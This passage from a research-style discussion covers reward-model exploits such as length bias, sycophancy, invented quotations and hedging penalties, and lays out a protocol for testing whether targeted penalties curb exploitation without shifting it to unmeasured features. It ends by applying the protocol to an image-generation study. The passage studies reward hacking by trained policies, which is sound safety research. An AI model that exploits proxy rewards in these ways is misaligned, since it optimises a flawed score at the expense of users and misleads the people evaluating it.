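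Audits also miss exploits. One audit found that Skywork-Llama-8B rewarded triple spaces and invented quotations, but it did not measure expressed confidence. Fein and colleagues found that the same model was biased against hedging, but did not test for triple spaces or invented quotations. A penalty based on either audit alone would not have addressed the exploits found by the other.

A list of known exploits is incomplete and applies to only one reward model. Even for that model, the direction of a bias can depend on the prompts. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to long correct solutions in school mathematics but slightly higher scores to longer answers to open-ended requests. A length penalty that suits open-ended requests would worsen the bias on mathematics problems.

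Links between exploits also vary by setting. Among the replies about personal conflicts, those that endorsed the user tended to be shorter. But according to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit either length or sycophancy became worse on both. A length penalty might therefore increase sycophancy in the first setting and reduce it in the second. Designers can use another project's exploit list as hypotheses, but they need to test each exploit before penalizing it.

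### A test protocol

The following protocol would show whether a targeted penalty preserves more true reward than a uniform one, and whether exploitation has moved elsewhere. It combines Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations with the controls needed to compare the two penalties.

1. Audit the reward model that training will use. Make pairs of outputs that differ in one feature, on the same kinds of prompts as in training, and record which output scores higher.
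2. Choose the features to measure before training starts. For text, Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Refusals and formatting are sensible additions, and an automated search for biases can suggest more.
3. Train policies from the same reference model with no penalty, a KL penalty at several weights, the targeted penalty at several strengths, and an equally strong penalty on an irrelevant feature. Use several random seeds for each.
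4. Compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence, and again at the same score on the original, uncorrected proxy.
5. Generate new outputs from each policy for the same prompts. Measure the average and spread of every chosen feature, along with a held-out metric whose criteria differ from those of the training reward.
6. Have people compare the matched outputs without knowing which policy produced them.
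7. Repeat the experiment with a reference model from a different developer.

The seventh step follows from the first theorem, in which the same correction succeeds with one reference model and fails with another. Testing two reference models can't cover every case, but opposite results would show that the correction does not generalize.

Detecting a true preference of 55% over 50% in human ratings, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, takes about 780 independent votes, which is more than many studies collect. Training requires more resources than rating. The protocol has eight settings (three KL weights, three targeted strengths and one for each of the other two conditions), and running each with three seeds and two reference models takes 48 training runs. Best-of-n selection is a less demanding first screen because it requires no training, and it can already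 reveal a correction that picks worse answers.

Even if every result were favorable, exploitation could still have moved to a feature that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel".

### Applying the protocol to an image study

The theorems do not depend on outputs being text, so the protocol also applies to image generators. Chen and colleagues' D²-Align experiment, which corrected HPS with a learned vector, already included several parts of the protocol, including measures of variety and a blind human comparison.

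The main gap is that the human vote compared policies with different HPS scores. It left out the only baseline that matched D²-Align's HPS score, Flow-GRPO trained on both HPS and CLIP. A blind comparison of these two would take little work and would test whether people value the extra variety that D²-Align preserved.

The protocol would also add a KL penalty tuned for HPS and an irrelevant-feature control that uses a random vector instead of the learned one.

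The measured features should also include average saturation and brightness. The tonal measure captures only variation between pictures, so it would not change if every picture became more saturated by the same amount. Malformed objects and unrequested text appeared in other image experiments after reward training, so exploitation could plausibly shift to them, but measuring them would require a detector or human labels. The main experiment used one reference model, FLUX.1 Dev. Repeating it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 would show whether the learned correction still helps when the original pictures have different tendencies.
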